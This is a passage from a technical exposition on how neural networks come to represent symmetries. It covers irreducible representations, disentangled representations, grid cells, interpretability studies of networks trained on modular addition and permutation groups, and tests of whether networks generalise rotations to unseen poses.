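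Ordinary networks use real weights. A single real neuron could only have $\rho = 1$ or $\rho = -1$, which limits it to the constant and alternating waves. But two real neurons can together compute the squared magnitude of a complex neuron's output. If $w = a + ib$ and the inputs are real, then $|w \cdot x|^2 = (a \cdot x)^2 + (b \cdot x)^2$, so one neuron can have the cosine as its weights and another the sine, and a later step adds the squares of their outputs. Marchetti and colleagues note that this kind of squared output appears in Adelson and Bergen's 1985 model of how people perceive motion.

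### Any finite group

If the order of transformations matters, some irreps consist of matrices, so a unit needs a matrix of weights for each group element instead of a single number. Write $W_i(g)$ for the weights of unit $i$ at element $g$. Theorem 10 of Marchetti and colleagues makes three assumptions:

- Applying any group element to the weights leaves the network's function unchanged. This follows from invariance in the inputs whenever one can transfer a transformation from the inputs to the weights, as on the calendar.
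- The network has *unitary symmetries*. This means that if two settings of the weights compute the same function, and each unit's weights have the same total size in both, then each unit's weights differ only by a unitary matrix, which is the matrix version of a phase.
- Each unit can produce every matrix of its size as output, given a suitable input.

Then every unit has the form

$$
W_i(g) = W_i'\, \rho_i(g)^\dagger,
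$$

where $\rho_i$ is an irrep made of unitary matrices, $\dagger$ gives the inverse of such a matrix, and $W_i'$ is a fixed matrix that the theorem doesn't determine. The proof follows the calendar argument. Each $g$ multiplies the unit's weights by some unitary matrix $\rho_i(g)$, these matrices must combine as the group elements do, and the last assumption prevents them from splitting into smaller blocks.

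Theorem 10 limits each unit to one of the group's irreps but doesn't determine which one. One invariant network could use the wave with one cycle a year while another used the wave with five, and several units could hold the same wave. Corollary 11 also requires $W^\dagger W = |G|\, I$, where $|G|$ is the number of elements in the group and $I$ is the identity matrix. The units' weights are then orthogonal, and the first layer loses no information. An invariant network that meets this requirement must hold every irrep exactly once. For the twelve shifts, these are the twelve complex waves. For the six rotations and reflections of a triangle, they are two irreps made of single numbers and one made of two-by-two matrices.

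### Reading the group from the weights

A network that meets the corollary's conditions contains the group's entire multiplication table. Scale the weights so that the element that changes nothing has the identity matrix in every unit. The list $W(g)$ of all the units' weights at $g$ then serves as a label for $g$. On the calendar, multiplying the labels for the five-month and nine-month shifts, unit by unit, gives the label for the two-month shift. In general,

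$$
gh = \underset{l}{\arg\min}\; \| W(g) \odot W(h) - W(l) \|,
$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit. With exact weights, the right label is at distance zero and every other label is at distance $\sqrt{2|G|}$, about 4.9 for the calendar.

This gap leaves room for error, and Theorem 17 gives a safe amount. Let $L$ be the largest entry, ignoring sign, of $W^\dagger W - |G|\, I$. For each $g$, measure how much the network's function changes when $g$ acts on the weights. Let $\omega_g$ be the largest difference in any unit's weights, after the best unitary correction, that a change of this size allows. The recovered table is correct if $L \le |G|/2$ and, for every $g$,

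$$
\omega_g < \frac{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{L}{|G|}}}{\sqrt{|G| + L} + 1}.
$$

With $L = 0$, the limit for the calendar is about 0.16. Each unit's list of weights has length $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$, so the error can be just under 5 per cent of that length. For a group with 1,200 elements, it must be below 0.1 per cent. Recovery may still work with larger errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

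Marchetti and colleagues tested the method on three small groups: the six-step cycle, the symmetries of a triangle, and the eight settings of three independent switches. They trained networks on pairs of random signals, one a transformed copy of the other, and penalised both unequal outputs and non-orthogonal weights. The networks recovered all three multiplication tables. With noise added to the data, most of 20 runs still succeeded at noise levels of up to about half a standard deviation, after which accuracy fell sharply. The test was made easier because the researchers chose unit sizes to match the irreps. A group is commutative exactly when all its complex irreps are single numbers, so including a two-by-two unit built in the fact that order matters in the triangle's group.

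### What the conditions leave out

| Condition | What falls outside it |
| --- | --- |
| The input is a signal on the group, with one number for each element | Most real inputs. A rotating image splits into rings that one can treat as copies of the group, but its central pixel stays still, and the theory doesn't yet handle such fixed points. |
| The network has unitary symmetries | Networks in which very different weights compute the same function. Nobody has shown whether attention, the operation with which language models combine information from different words, meets the condition. |
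| The network is already invariant, or nearly so | Any account of whether training makes it invariant |
| The theorem determines each unit only up to a linear change | Exact agreement of weights. Two networks can hold the same wave with different phases, or mix the entries of a matrix irrep differently. |

The second condition is important, despite its technical name. As Higgins and colleagues point out, convolutional networks for images have translation symmetry built in because they apply the same filter at every position. Suppose twelve neurons hold copies of one filter, each moved one month further along the calendar, and the next layer adds their outputs with equal weights. Shifting the input only changes which neuron produces which output, so the sum is exactly invariant whatever the filter's shape, even if it is a single spike.

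The deep-network version of the theorem excludes this case by requiring the later layers to give each first-layer neuron a different nonzero weight when their input is near zero. Almost every random choice of weights meets this requirement, but engineers often build in equal weights, and training could also produce them. Invariance forces a neuron's weights to form a wave only if the network can't achieve invariance by swapping the roles of its neurons.

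The theorem applies to networks that are already invariant, or close to it. It doesn't imply that training will produce such a network, and training on symmetric data may never do so. Studying how networks become invariant requires experiments that follow training step by step, as researchers have done with group multiplication.

### Keeping each change separate

Research on disentangled representations aims to keep the information that invariance discards, with each kind of change in its own part of the representation. Higgins and colleagues gave this aim a definition in terms of symmetry. Suppose the world's symmetries split into independent groups, $G = G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$, such as horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes in their grid world. Let $f$ take each state of the world to the network's representation of it. The representation is disentangled with respect to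 this split if:

1. $G$ acts on the representation as well as on the world.
2. $f$ is equivariant.
3. The representation divides into parts $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, and each $G_i$ changes only $Z_i$.

It is *linearly* disentangled if the transformations also act on the parts through matrices.

Rotations in three dimensions don't split into independent rotations about three axes, because their order matters. Turning a book 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. A disentangled representation therefore has to keep these rotations together in one part.

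The linear version leads back to circles. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, studied a dot on an $N \times N$ grid whose opposite edges join. Two numbers describe the dot's position, but they proved that a linearly disentangled representation needs four. As on the calendar, a single real number can't follow a cycle of more than two steps, so on all but the smallest grids each direction needs a plane to rotate in:

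$$
f(x, y) = \left(e^{2\pi i x/N},\; e^{2\pi i y/N}\right).
$$

### What still pictures cannot show

The main theorem of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues shows that unordered observations don't determine how a symmetry acts. For example, an object that changes colour in steps might go from red to green to blue and back to red, or from red to blue to green and back to red. Unordered photographs would look the same in either case. Twelve pictures can follow one another round a cycle in 11!, or 39,916,800, different orders. The researchers conclude that a learner needs records that each contain an observation, an action and the observation that followed. They call this interaction with the environment, although a recording of someone else's actions would contain the same information.

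Their proof treats each picture only as a label, whereas real pictures often contain clues to their order. In their own experiment, a network trained only on still pictures of the grid recovered the dot's two coordinates, up to scale. But it had no information that the edges join, and when given four dimensions, it used only two. A modified network trained on transitions learned the four-dimensional version with two circles. *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments* (Quessard, Barrett and Clements, 2020) describes a method that also learned the structure of symmetric environments from sequences of interactions, and reports that better disentanglement went with better predictions.

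Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a limit that doesn't involve actions. Suppose an image depends on two independent factors, $u$ for position and $v$ for brightness, which have the same normal distribution centered on zero. The mixtures $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and have that same distribution. A model trained only on the images can't determine which pair generated them, and a representation that separates one pair must mix the other. Here a symmetry makes the concepts harder to find, because the joint distribution of $u$ and $v$ is unchanged by any rotation. Locatello and colleagues showed that even without this rotational symmetry, every set of two or more independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many mixed counterparts with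 the same distribution.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven data sets and 50 random starting points for each setting. The starting point and the tuning mattered more than the method. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors. This counts against the idea that the data alone lead learners to the same concepts, since changing only the random start could change which factors a model separated.

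The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data has structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this structure may lead some models to the true factors in practice. Those models would succeed partly because of biases built into their design or training, which other learning systems might not have.

### Actions with no inverse

*Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which an agent's actions form a group, counting two actions as the same if they always have the same result. Every action must be possible in every state, and each must have a single inverse that undoes it from every state. Eating an apple, for example, is not a symmetry, because no action brings the apple back.

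A two-by-two grid with joined edges meets both conditions, and its actions form a group of four elements. If one wall is added and a blocked move leaves the agent where it is, the number of distinct actions rises to 26. In the row with the wall, "left" ends in the same cell from either starting cell. The agent can always walk back, but no single command undoes "left" for both starting cells. If blocked moves count as impossible instead, there are 59 distinct actions. A ring of four cells with an item to eat has 64 or 20, depending on how blocked actions are treated.

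Dean and colleagues show that equivariance still makes sense in such worlds, with the same equation $f(a \cdot w) = a \cdot f(w)$ in the simplest case, and they also extend the definition of disentangling. But the argument that led to waves no longer applies. It required each transformation to act as a phase or a unitary matrix, which can always be undone. An action that merges two states can't be undone, so it can't act this way on a representation that distinguishes them. Because walls block movement and food runs out, the theorems about irreps apply at best to selected parts of everyday life, such as moving about in open space.

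### Edge filters

Image-recognition networks with different designs and training objectives often develop similar filters in their early layers, each responding to an edge at a particular place and angle. Neurons in the visual cortex of cats, monkeys and mice respond in much the same way. Marchetti and colleagues open their paper with this similarity, but their theorem doesn't explain it. These edge filters, called Gabor filters, are waves confined to a small window. Moving a filter across the image moves its window, and a change of phase can't reproduce that. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a theory of transformations that combine only locally might explain the filters.

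An older explanation for edge filters relies on the statistics of images. Olshausen and Field found that these filters arise when a model has to describe natural images using only a few active neurons at a time. Edge filters are widespread, which is good evidence that different learners find the same features in images, but only weak evidence that exact invariance is the reason.

### Grid cells

Grid cells, in a part of the mammalian brain called the entorhinal cortex, fit the theory much better. Each cell fires when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. The cells fall into a few modules, and the lattices within a module differ only by a shift. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review twenty years of theory and conclude that the cells support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding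 up one's movements. One piece of evidence is that animals became worse at path integration when experimenters disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact.

Symmetry comes in through the update rule. If $g(x)$ is the cells' activity at position $x$, some models require a matrix $W(\Delta x)$ for each step such that

$$
g(x + \Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\, g(x) \quad \text{for all } x.
$$

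For a given movement, the same matrix must update the activity wherever the animal is. This condition, linear equivariance under translation, forces the activity to consist of a small number of Fourier waves. As with the months, an *invariant* code would lose information about the animal's position.

Path integration also explains why the grids within a module share an orientation. Models that only encode position efficiently often favour place cells, which typically fire at one location each. Researchers can adjust these models to produce hexagonal grids, but some of the lattices are rotated relative to others. In several models, adding path integration aligns the lattices. This helps because one active cell and the direction and length of a step are enough to determine which cell should fire next when the lattices are shifted copies of each other.

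Translation symmetry doesn't explain why grid cells' patterns are hexagonal, because the update rule is equally compatible with stripes (one wave), a square grid (two perpendicular waves) and a hexagonal grid (three waves 60 degrees apart). In *On the optimality of grid cells*, Papadimitriou (2016) proved that nearly sinusoidal responses are best for measuring small movements along a line. In two dimensions, under further assumptions, the best response was a product of two sine waves, which gives a square pattern.

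In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that symmetry determines the overall shape of a network's activity but not whether its patterns are hexagonal. A position within a pattern that repeats in two directions can be described by two angles, which together trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The paper shows that path integration requires activity with this shape, given a few assumptions such as bounded activity, and recordings from grid cells have found it. Xu, Song and colleagues then built a network whose activity had to lie on a torus of adjustable size. Hexagonal patterns appeared reliably only at intermediate sizes, while smaller tori gave diffuse patterns and larger ones gave squares.

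Artificial networks trained to navigate have also developed grid-like units, but the pattern depends on the modeller's choices. Cueva and Wei trained networks to report map coordinates, allowed negative activity, and often found square grids. Sorscher and colleagues trained networks to predict artificial place cells, each with a central peak and a surrounding dip, and found hexagonal grids. A plain bump fits real place cells better than this shape does. The dip makes one range of spatial frequencies stand out in the target, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many targets that are more realistic produce no grids in this framework. They also objected that the grids need finely tuned settings, though Dorrell and Whittington consider this objection less serious because the brain could use those settings.

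Even the training procedure can change the lattice, though its settings have nothing to do with the symmetry of the space. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), a network that navigated by vision alone developed hexagonal grids only with a low learning rate and a strict cap on the size of each update. With faster training and no cap, square-like grids became widespread.

These networks may not use their grid-like units to navigate. Two research groups found that some of them track position with units that fire in stripes, and can do so without their grid units. Chu and colleagues explained that the networks break movement in the plane into separate one-dimensional problems, and that the grid units form from the stripes because the training target rewards grid units.

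## Networks trained on group multiplication

Multiplication tables make a cleaner test than brains or navigation networks, because researchers know the symmetry exactly. A network receives two elements $a$ and $b$ of a finite group and scores every element of the group. Its answer is the element with the highest score. The right answer is the product $ab$, the single transformation that has the same effect as $b$ followed by $a$. For the twelve calendar shifts, this means adding the two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12, which is called addition modulo 12. The network receives each element as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, so the inputs don't show that some months are closer together than others.

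Researchers usually train the network on part of the group's multiplication table and test it on the rest. The network typically memorises the training pairs early and gets the remaining pairs right only much later, often suddenly. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

These experiments test the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A circuit is a set of linked units and weights that carries out one computation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways contain the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow the same principles, but which of the possible circuits a given network contains is somewhat arbitrary. Analyzing one network therefore reveals which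 features and circuits the others contain if the strong version is true, but only what kinds to expect if just the weak version is true.

### Adding months with waves

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer (the design behind most language models) that had learned to add modulo 113, and found that it used sine and cosine waves. The same method works for adding months, which is addition modulo 12. If January is 0, June (5) plus October (9) is 14, which becomes 2 after subtracting 12, so the answer is March.

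1. Place each month on a circle, 30 degrees apart. June is at 150 degrees, with coordinates $(-0.87, 0.50)$, and October is at 270 degrees, at $(0, -1)$.
2. Combine the coordinates with the school formulas for adding angles. The new cosine is $(-0.87)(0) - (0.50)(-1) = 0.50$, and the new sine is $(0.50)(0) + (-0.87)(-1) = 0.87$. This point is at 60 degrees, where March is.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and the new point.

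March gets the highest score, 1, but February and April get 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. A second wave helps. With five cycles a year, neighbouring months are 150 degrees apart, so their scores differ sharply:

| Months away from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score from one cycle a year | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |
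| Score from five cycles a year | 1 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The gap between the right answer and the runner-up grows from 0.13 to 1. Every wave peaks at the right answer, while the errors of different waves partly cancel.

Step 2 requires multiplying one input by another, which is awkward for most networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that use the same circles without this multiplication. The paper calls the earlier method the Clock and this one the Pizza. The Pizza method averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. For June and October, the average lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, so the answer is again March. All pairs of months that add up to March have their average on the same line through the centre, so the network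 only needs to find the line. It can do this with an absolute value, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The method fails for opposite months, such as January and July, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. The network then needs another wave.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes how training settings can determine which method a network learns, and how both can appear in a single network. Two networks can therefore represent the months in the same way but compute with them differently.

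### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm at a more abstract level. On the calendar, the wave with three cycles a year repeats every four months, so it gives only the answer's remainder after division by 4. The wave with four cycles a year gives the remainder after division by 3. Together the two remainders determine the month, because no two months share both. This is a case of the Chinese remainder theorem. A prime number like 113 has no such divisors, but each neuron still responds most to numbers that are close together on its own circle, so a few circles that arrange the numbers differently can single out the answer in roughly the same way.

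This account predicts how many waves a network needs. If the network draws $m$ waves at random for addition modulo $n$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

$$
m > \frac{2 \ln n - 2 \ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.
$$

For $n = 113$, with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, six of the 56 available waves are enough. Nanda and colleagues had found between three and eight. McCracken and colleagues also trained networks on moduli of very different sizes and found that the number of waves grew with the logarithm of $n$, as predicted. The exception is that a network with a single hidden layer learns all the waves if it receives its inputs directly. Adding another layer or a trainable encoding of the inputs cuts the number sharply.

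*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through geometry. Each of the two inputs lies on a circle, so the pair lies on a torus, and the paper argues that the different kinds of network all turn this torus into scores in the same way. The paper covers only modular addition.

Whether these networks agree depends on how coarsely one describes them. They differ in which individual waves they use and sometimes in whether they use the Clock or Pizza algorithm, but they all combine a few random waves. A coarse enough description would fit any network that adds correctly. McCracken and colleagues' description avoids this problem because it leads to a numerical prediction that could have been wrong.

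### From waves to matrices

In other groups, matrix irreps take the place of waves. Let $\rho(a)$ be the matrix that an irrep assigns to $a$. The network could look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, and score each possible answer $c$ by

$$
\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right),
$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If $c = ab$, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace possible. For a rotation of the calendar, the trace is twice the cosine of the angle, so the Clock is a special case.

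The group that researchers have studied most after modular addition is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five things, such as cards in a row. Order matters in this group, so some of its irreps need matrices. Apart from the trivial irrep, which assigns 1 to everything, $S_5$ has six irreps. The simplest is the sign, which is 1 for rearrangements made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest, so it can rule out only half the answers. The standard irrep uses four-by-four matrices, and its trace is the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus 1. The trace is 4 for the right answer and 2 for the closest wrong ones, which have two cards swapped.

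### The 2023 experiment

Chughtai and colleagues first studied a network with 128 hidden neurons that they had trained on 40 per cent of the table for $S_5$. Its scores matched the traces of only two irreps, the sign and the standard, which together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. The rest was apparently noise, since removing it lowered the network's loss (its measure of error) by 70 per cent. Of the neurons, 7 corresponded to the sign irrep, 119 corresponded to the standard irrep, and 2 were always off.

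They then trained a plain network and a transformer on seven groups, with four random initializations each. Two of the groups were cyclic, two were the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and three were groups of permutations. Irreps explained nearly all the structure in the first and last layers of every network, which supports weak universality.

For strong universality they trained 50 networks on $S_5$ that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training:

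| Irrep of $S_5$ | Size of its matrices | How often the 50 networks learned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | 1 | Among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 | Among the two most common |
| Standard times sign | 4 | Less often |
| Two further irreps | 5 | About as often as standard times sign |
| The largest irrep | 6 | Never |

Most networks learned two irreps, but some learned more. Networks with the same design and task therefore contained different parts, which counts against strong universality. Some irreps were clearly more common than others, so the choice was not purely random. Matrix size doesn't explain this preference, because the standard irrep and its product with the sign irrep have matrices of the same size, yet networks learned the product less often, even though it would give better performance for the same total weight. Transformers learned fewer irreps than plain networks,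 although they had more parameters.

### Matrices or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks for $S_5$ and 100 for $S_6$, and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, neurons test which cosets the answer belongs to. A coset is the set formed by combining every member of a smaller group inside the group with the same fixed element. For example, the rearrangements that leave card 1 where it is form a smaller group. Following each with a swap of places 1 and 5 gives a coset, the set of all rearrangements that move card 1 to place 5.

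A neuron can test for this coset by adding two numbers. The five places are labelled 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron receives the label of the place where $b$, which acts first, puts card 1. It also receives minus the label of the place whose card $a$ moves to place 5. If these are the same place, the labels cancel and card 1 ends up in place 5. Otherwise the sum is not zero, which rules out the whole coset. The neurons in these networks are ReLUs, which turn negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with opposite signs is needed to detect those sums. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

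The neurons fit this pattern closely. Stander and colleagues looked for the subgroup whose cosets best explained each neuron's values. For over 99.2 per cent of neurons, the values varied less within those cosets than overall, and for the vast majority they were almost constant within each coset. If this account is right, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should improve the networks, because a single neuron could then respond to both positive and negative sums. The change kept accuracy perfect and cut the average loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

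The scores alone can't show which of the two accounts is correct. A network that counts the card-and-place cosets containing both $ab$ and $c$ is counting the cards that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, and this count equals 1 plus the trace of the standard irrep.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed how the two accounts fit together. In the networks that they could explain, a neuron's weight for the element $g$ has the form

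$$
w(g) = u^\top \rho(g)\, v,
$$

where $u$ is a fixed list of numbers and $v$ belongs to a small set of vectors that the irrep only permutes. For the standard irrep, this set can be five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one for each card. Rearranging the cards rearranges the arrows. The weight therefore depends on $g$ only through where $g$ moves one card, which gives the coset pattern, and it is also a combination of the entries of $\rho(g)$, which gives the irrep pattern. Wu and colleagues proved that a set of weights shows both patterns exactly when it has this form.

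This also explains why the standard irrep is so common. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of arrows. The smallest set of arrows for the standard irrep has five members, so its circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest set for its product with the sign has ten, so that circuit needs 100. The smaller an irrep's smallest set of arrows, the more common Chughtai and colleagues found it to be.

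To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network in less time than testing every input would take. An explanation that misses something important should fail to give a useful guarantee. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on $S_5$, and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks with no guarantee lacked part of the expected structure, such as neurons for some pairs of arrows. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. This result is weak evidence against the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and different choices might have worked better.

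Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction. Passing those interventions is therefore also weak evidence for the coset account. Researchers now have a good description of single neurons, since every network that Wu and colleagues examined showed both patterns. How the neurons work together remains unclear in about half of the networks, even though the task is small and its mathematics is completely known.

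### Why each neuron ends up with one irrep

These experiments show what networks learn but not why. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues proved much of the missing explanation in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. Their network has two layers, and its neurons square their input instead of using a ReLU. Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for $a$, one for $b$ and one for the output. All three start in random directions, and training follows gradient flow, which changes the weights in infinitely small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

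Squaring provides the multiplication that the Clock needs, because $(p+q)^2 = p^2 + 2pq + q^2$ contains the product $pq$. Each list of weights starts as a mixture of all the group's irreps. For any finite group, He and colleagues proved that with probability 1, every neuron ends up with a single nontrivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). If the irrep consists of matrices, the weights also take the form $u^\top \rho(g)\, v$. The proof doesn't show that $v$ comes from a small set that the irrep permutes, so it establishes the irrep pattern but not the coset pattern.

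The mechanism is easiest to see in a commutative group, where each irrep is a wave. Suppose that wave $k$ has the same strength $\alpha_k$ in a neuron's input and output weights, and that the phases already match. Then

$$
\frac{d\alpha_k}{dt} \propto \alpha_k^2 - s\,\alpha_k,
$$

where $s$ is the same for all waves and keeps the total size of the weights fixed. A wave with strength $\alpha_k$ therefore grows at a relative rate of $\alpha_k - s$, and the ratio between a stronger wave and a weaker one always increases. Whichever wave starts out strongest wins, and the others fade away.

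He et al. proved that a random starting direction gives every wave the same chance of being strongest if the group is commutative and no irrep except the trivial one is its own conjugate. Addition modulo 113 or any other odd number meets these conditions, but the calendar doesn't, because its alternating wave is its own conjugate.

With enough neurons, the random choices average out. Consider modulus 15 and the inputs 4 and 9. Up to scale and a constant, the right answer, 13, gets a score of 2, while 8 (4 + 4) and 3 (9 + 9 modulo 15) each get 1, and all other numbers get 0. The two errors, at 8 and 3, come from the terms $p^2$ and $q^2$. They never outweigh the right answer, so the network gets every sum right.

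### What width does

If every neuron picks a wave at random, a wide network will contain all of them and a narrow one only some. He and colleagues treat the neurons as independent in the early phase of training, which makes this easy to calculate. For addition modulo 113, with 56 waves to choose from, the expected numbers are:

| Neurons in each network | Waves in one network | Waves that two networks share |
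| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| 56 | 35.6 | 22.6 |
| 128 | 50.4 | 45.4 |
| 512 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

Two networks with ten neurons each would have almost no waves in common, while two with 512 each would have all of them in common. The wide networks agree because each contains every wave, not because the task favours certain ones.

No wave has an advantage in this task, because an answer that is off by one is just as wrong as one off by fifty. In the calendar's formula for $\lambda_k$, $c_0$ is therefore 1 and all the other strengths are 0, so every $\lambda_k$ equals 1.

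Real networks don't always follow the calculation. The transformers that learned addition modulo 113 used only three to eight waves, although their 512 hidden neurons would have been enough for nearly all 56 if each neuron had chosen independently. They also had a trainable encoding of the inputs, which McCracken and colleagues found reduces the number of waves. Chughtai and colleagues varied the width for $S_5$ from 32 to 256 neurons and saw no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. Width should make networks agree in the simple setting of the theorem, but there is little evidence yet that it does so elsewhere.

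For $S_4$, the group of rearrangements of four things, He and colleagues found that more neurons learned irreps with larger matrices than irreps with smaller ones. They suggest that larger irreps have an early advantage because a random list of weights contains more of them. This explanation is plausible, but the result is an observation, not a theorem. It also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that none of 50 networks learned the largest irrep of $S_5$. However, He and colleagues counted neurons, while the earlier experiment counted networks in which an irrep affected the scores. The two experiments also used different kinds of neuron, and Wu and colleagues' count of 25 or 100 neurons per circuit applies to ReLUs, not to squares.

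### Which irreps training selects

The proof by He and colleagues covers only two-layer networks trained on the complete multiplication table, so it can't explain how networks learn to multiply pairs they have never seen. It also relies on an approximation that is accurate only while the network's outputs are small. Training happens in two stages, first for the directions of the weights and then for their overall scale. For groups with matrix irreps, nobody has worked out the probability that a neuron ends up with each irrep.

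*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists a version of this as an open problem. A network with one hidden layer of fixed width starts from normally distributed random weights and is trained on the multiplication of any finite group, using gradient flow with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The irreps that appear in the trained network's scores are a random subset of the group's irreps, and the problem is to find the probability of each subset, given the width and the strength of the penalty. A solution would have to account for the frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues measured.

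Levine considers the question relevant to safety because algorithms that fit the training data equally well can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who knows only that a network has a low loss can't tell which algorithm it runs, so they can't predict what it will do on those inputs.

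## Whether networks extend a symmetry they have seen only in part

An abstraction should carry over to new cases. A child who has turned a few toys over in their hands can probably recognise a wardrobe lying on its back, even if they have only seen wardrobes upright. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether neural networks can do something similar. They trained the networks on images that showed most classes in every pose but left out a pose for one class.

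### A digit with one pose missing

Perin and Deny used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made $N$ copies of each image, rotated in equal steps around the full circle, so with $N = 8$ the steps were 45 degrees. The training data contained nine digits at every angle and the tenth at every angle except upright. The test was to classify the upright images of the tenth digit. They repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete one.

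Perin and Deny trained three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron (a plain network with no built-in knowledge of images), a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. With 8 angles, all three did about as well on new images in familiar poses as on the training images, but were considerably less accurate on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, instead of the usual 20 did not help, so there was no grokking. They also varied the number of angles from 2 to 64, and with enough angles the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

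The test is unfair only for 6 and 9. When the upright 9 is missing, the training data still contain upside-down 6s that look just like it and are labeled 6, so even a network that had fully learned rotation would fail.

### Why very wide networks rely on nearby examples

To explain these results, Perin and Deny used the known fact that training changes each weight less as a network's layers get wider, and that in the limit of infinite width the network acts as a kernel method. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, and here the network's design fixes it before training starts. The method predicts a new image's label by adding up the image's similarities to the training images, each multiplied by a coefficient. It sets the coefficients so that the same sum reproduces every training label.

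The argument then takes four steps:

1. Take one image of digit A and one of digit B, each in $N$ poses. Label the A poses $+1$ and the B poses $-1$, then remove one pose and predict its label.
2. For a plain network, rotating two images by the same angle doesn't change their similarity. If the poses of A and B also alternate evenly around a circle, the table of all similarities is circulant, like the table of months.
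3. The eigenvectors of this table are therefore waves. The labels $+1, -1, +1, -1, \dots$ are one of them, the alternating wave with $N$ cycles.
4. The error on the missing pose depends only on the eigenvalues:

$$
\varepsilon = \frac{1/\lambda_N}{\text{average of } 1/\lambda_k \text{ over all } 2N \text{ waves}}.
$$

If the true label is $+1$, the prediction is $1 - \varepsilon$, so the method picks the right class when $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

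Suppose the rows of the four-by-four matrix used earlier for January, April, July and October now stand for A upright, B upright, A upside down and B upside down. With strengths 4, 2 and 1, each image is more similar to the other digit than to its own upside-down copy. The eigenvalues are 9, 3, 3 and 1, which gives an error of 2.25 and a prediction of −1.25, in the wrong class. If we swap the last two strengths, each image is more similar to its own upside-down copy. The eigenvalues become 8, 2, 2 and 4, the error falls to 0.73, and the prediction is correct. The two matrices have the same symmetry and differ only in the similarities.

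The number of poses matters for the same reason. Perin and Deny place the two classes on parallel rings, with the points of one ring halfway between those of the other. If the rings have radius 1 and lie one unit apart, and two points at distance $d$ have similarity $e^{-d^2}$, the formula gives:

| Poses per class | Error on the missing pose | Predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.08 | Wrong |
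| 4 | 1.06 | Wrong |
| 8 | 0.22 | Right |
| 16 | Below 0.001 | Right |

With 8 poses, the missing point's nearest neighbours on its own ring are closer to it than any point on the other ring.

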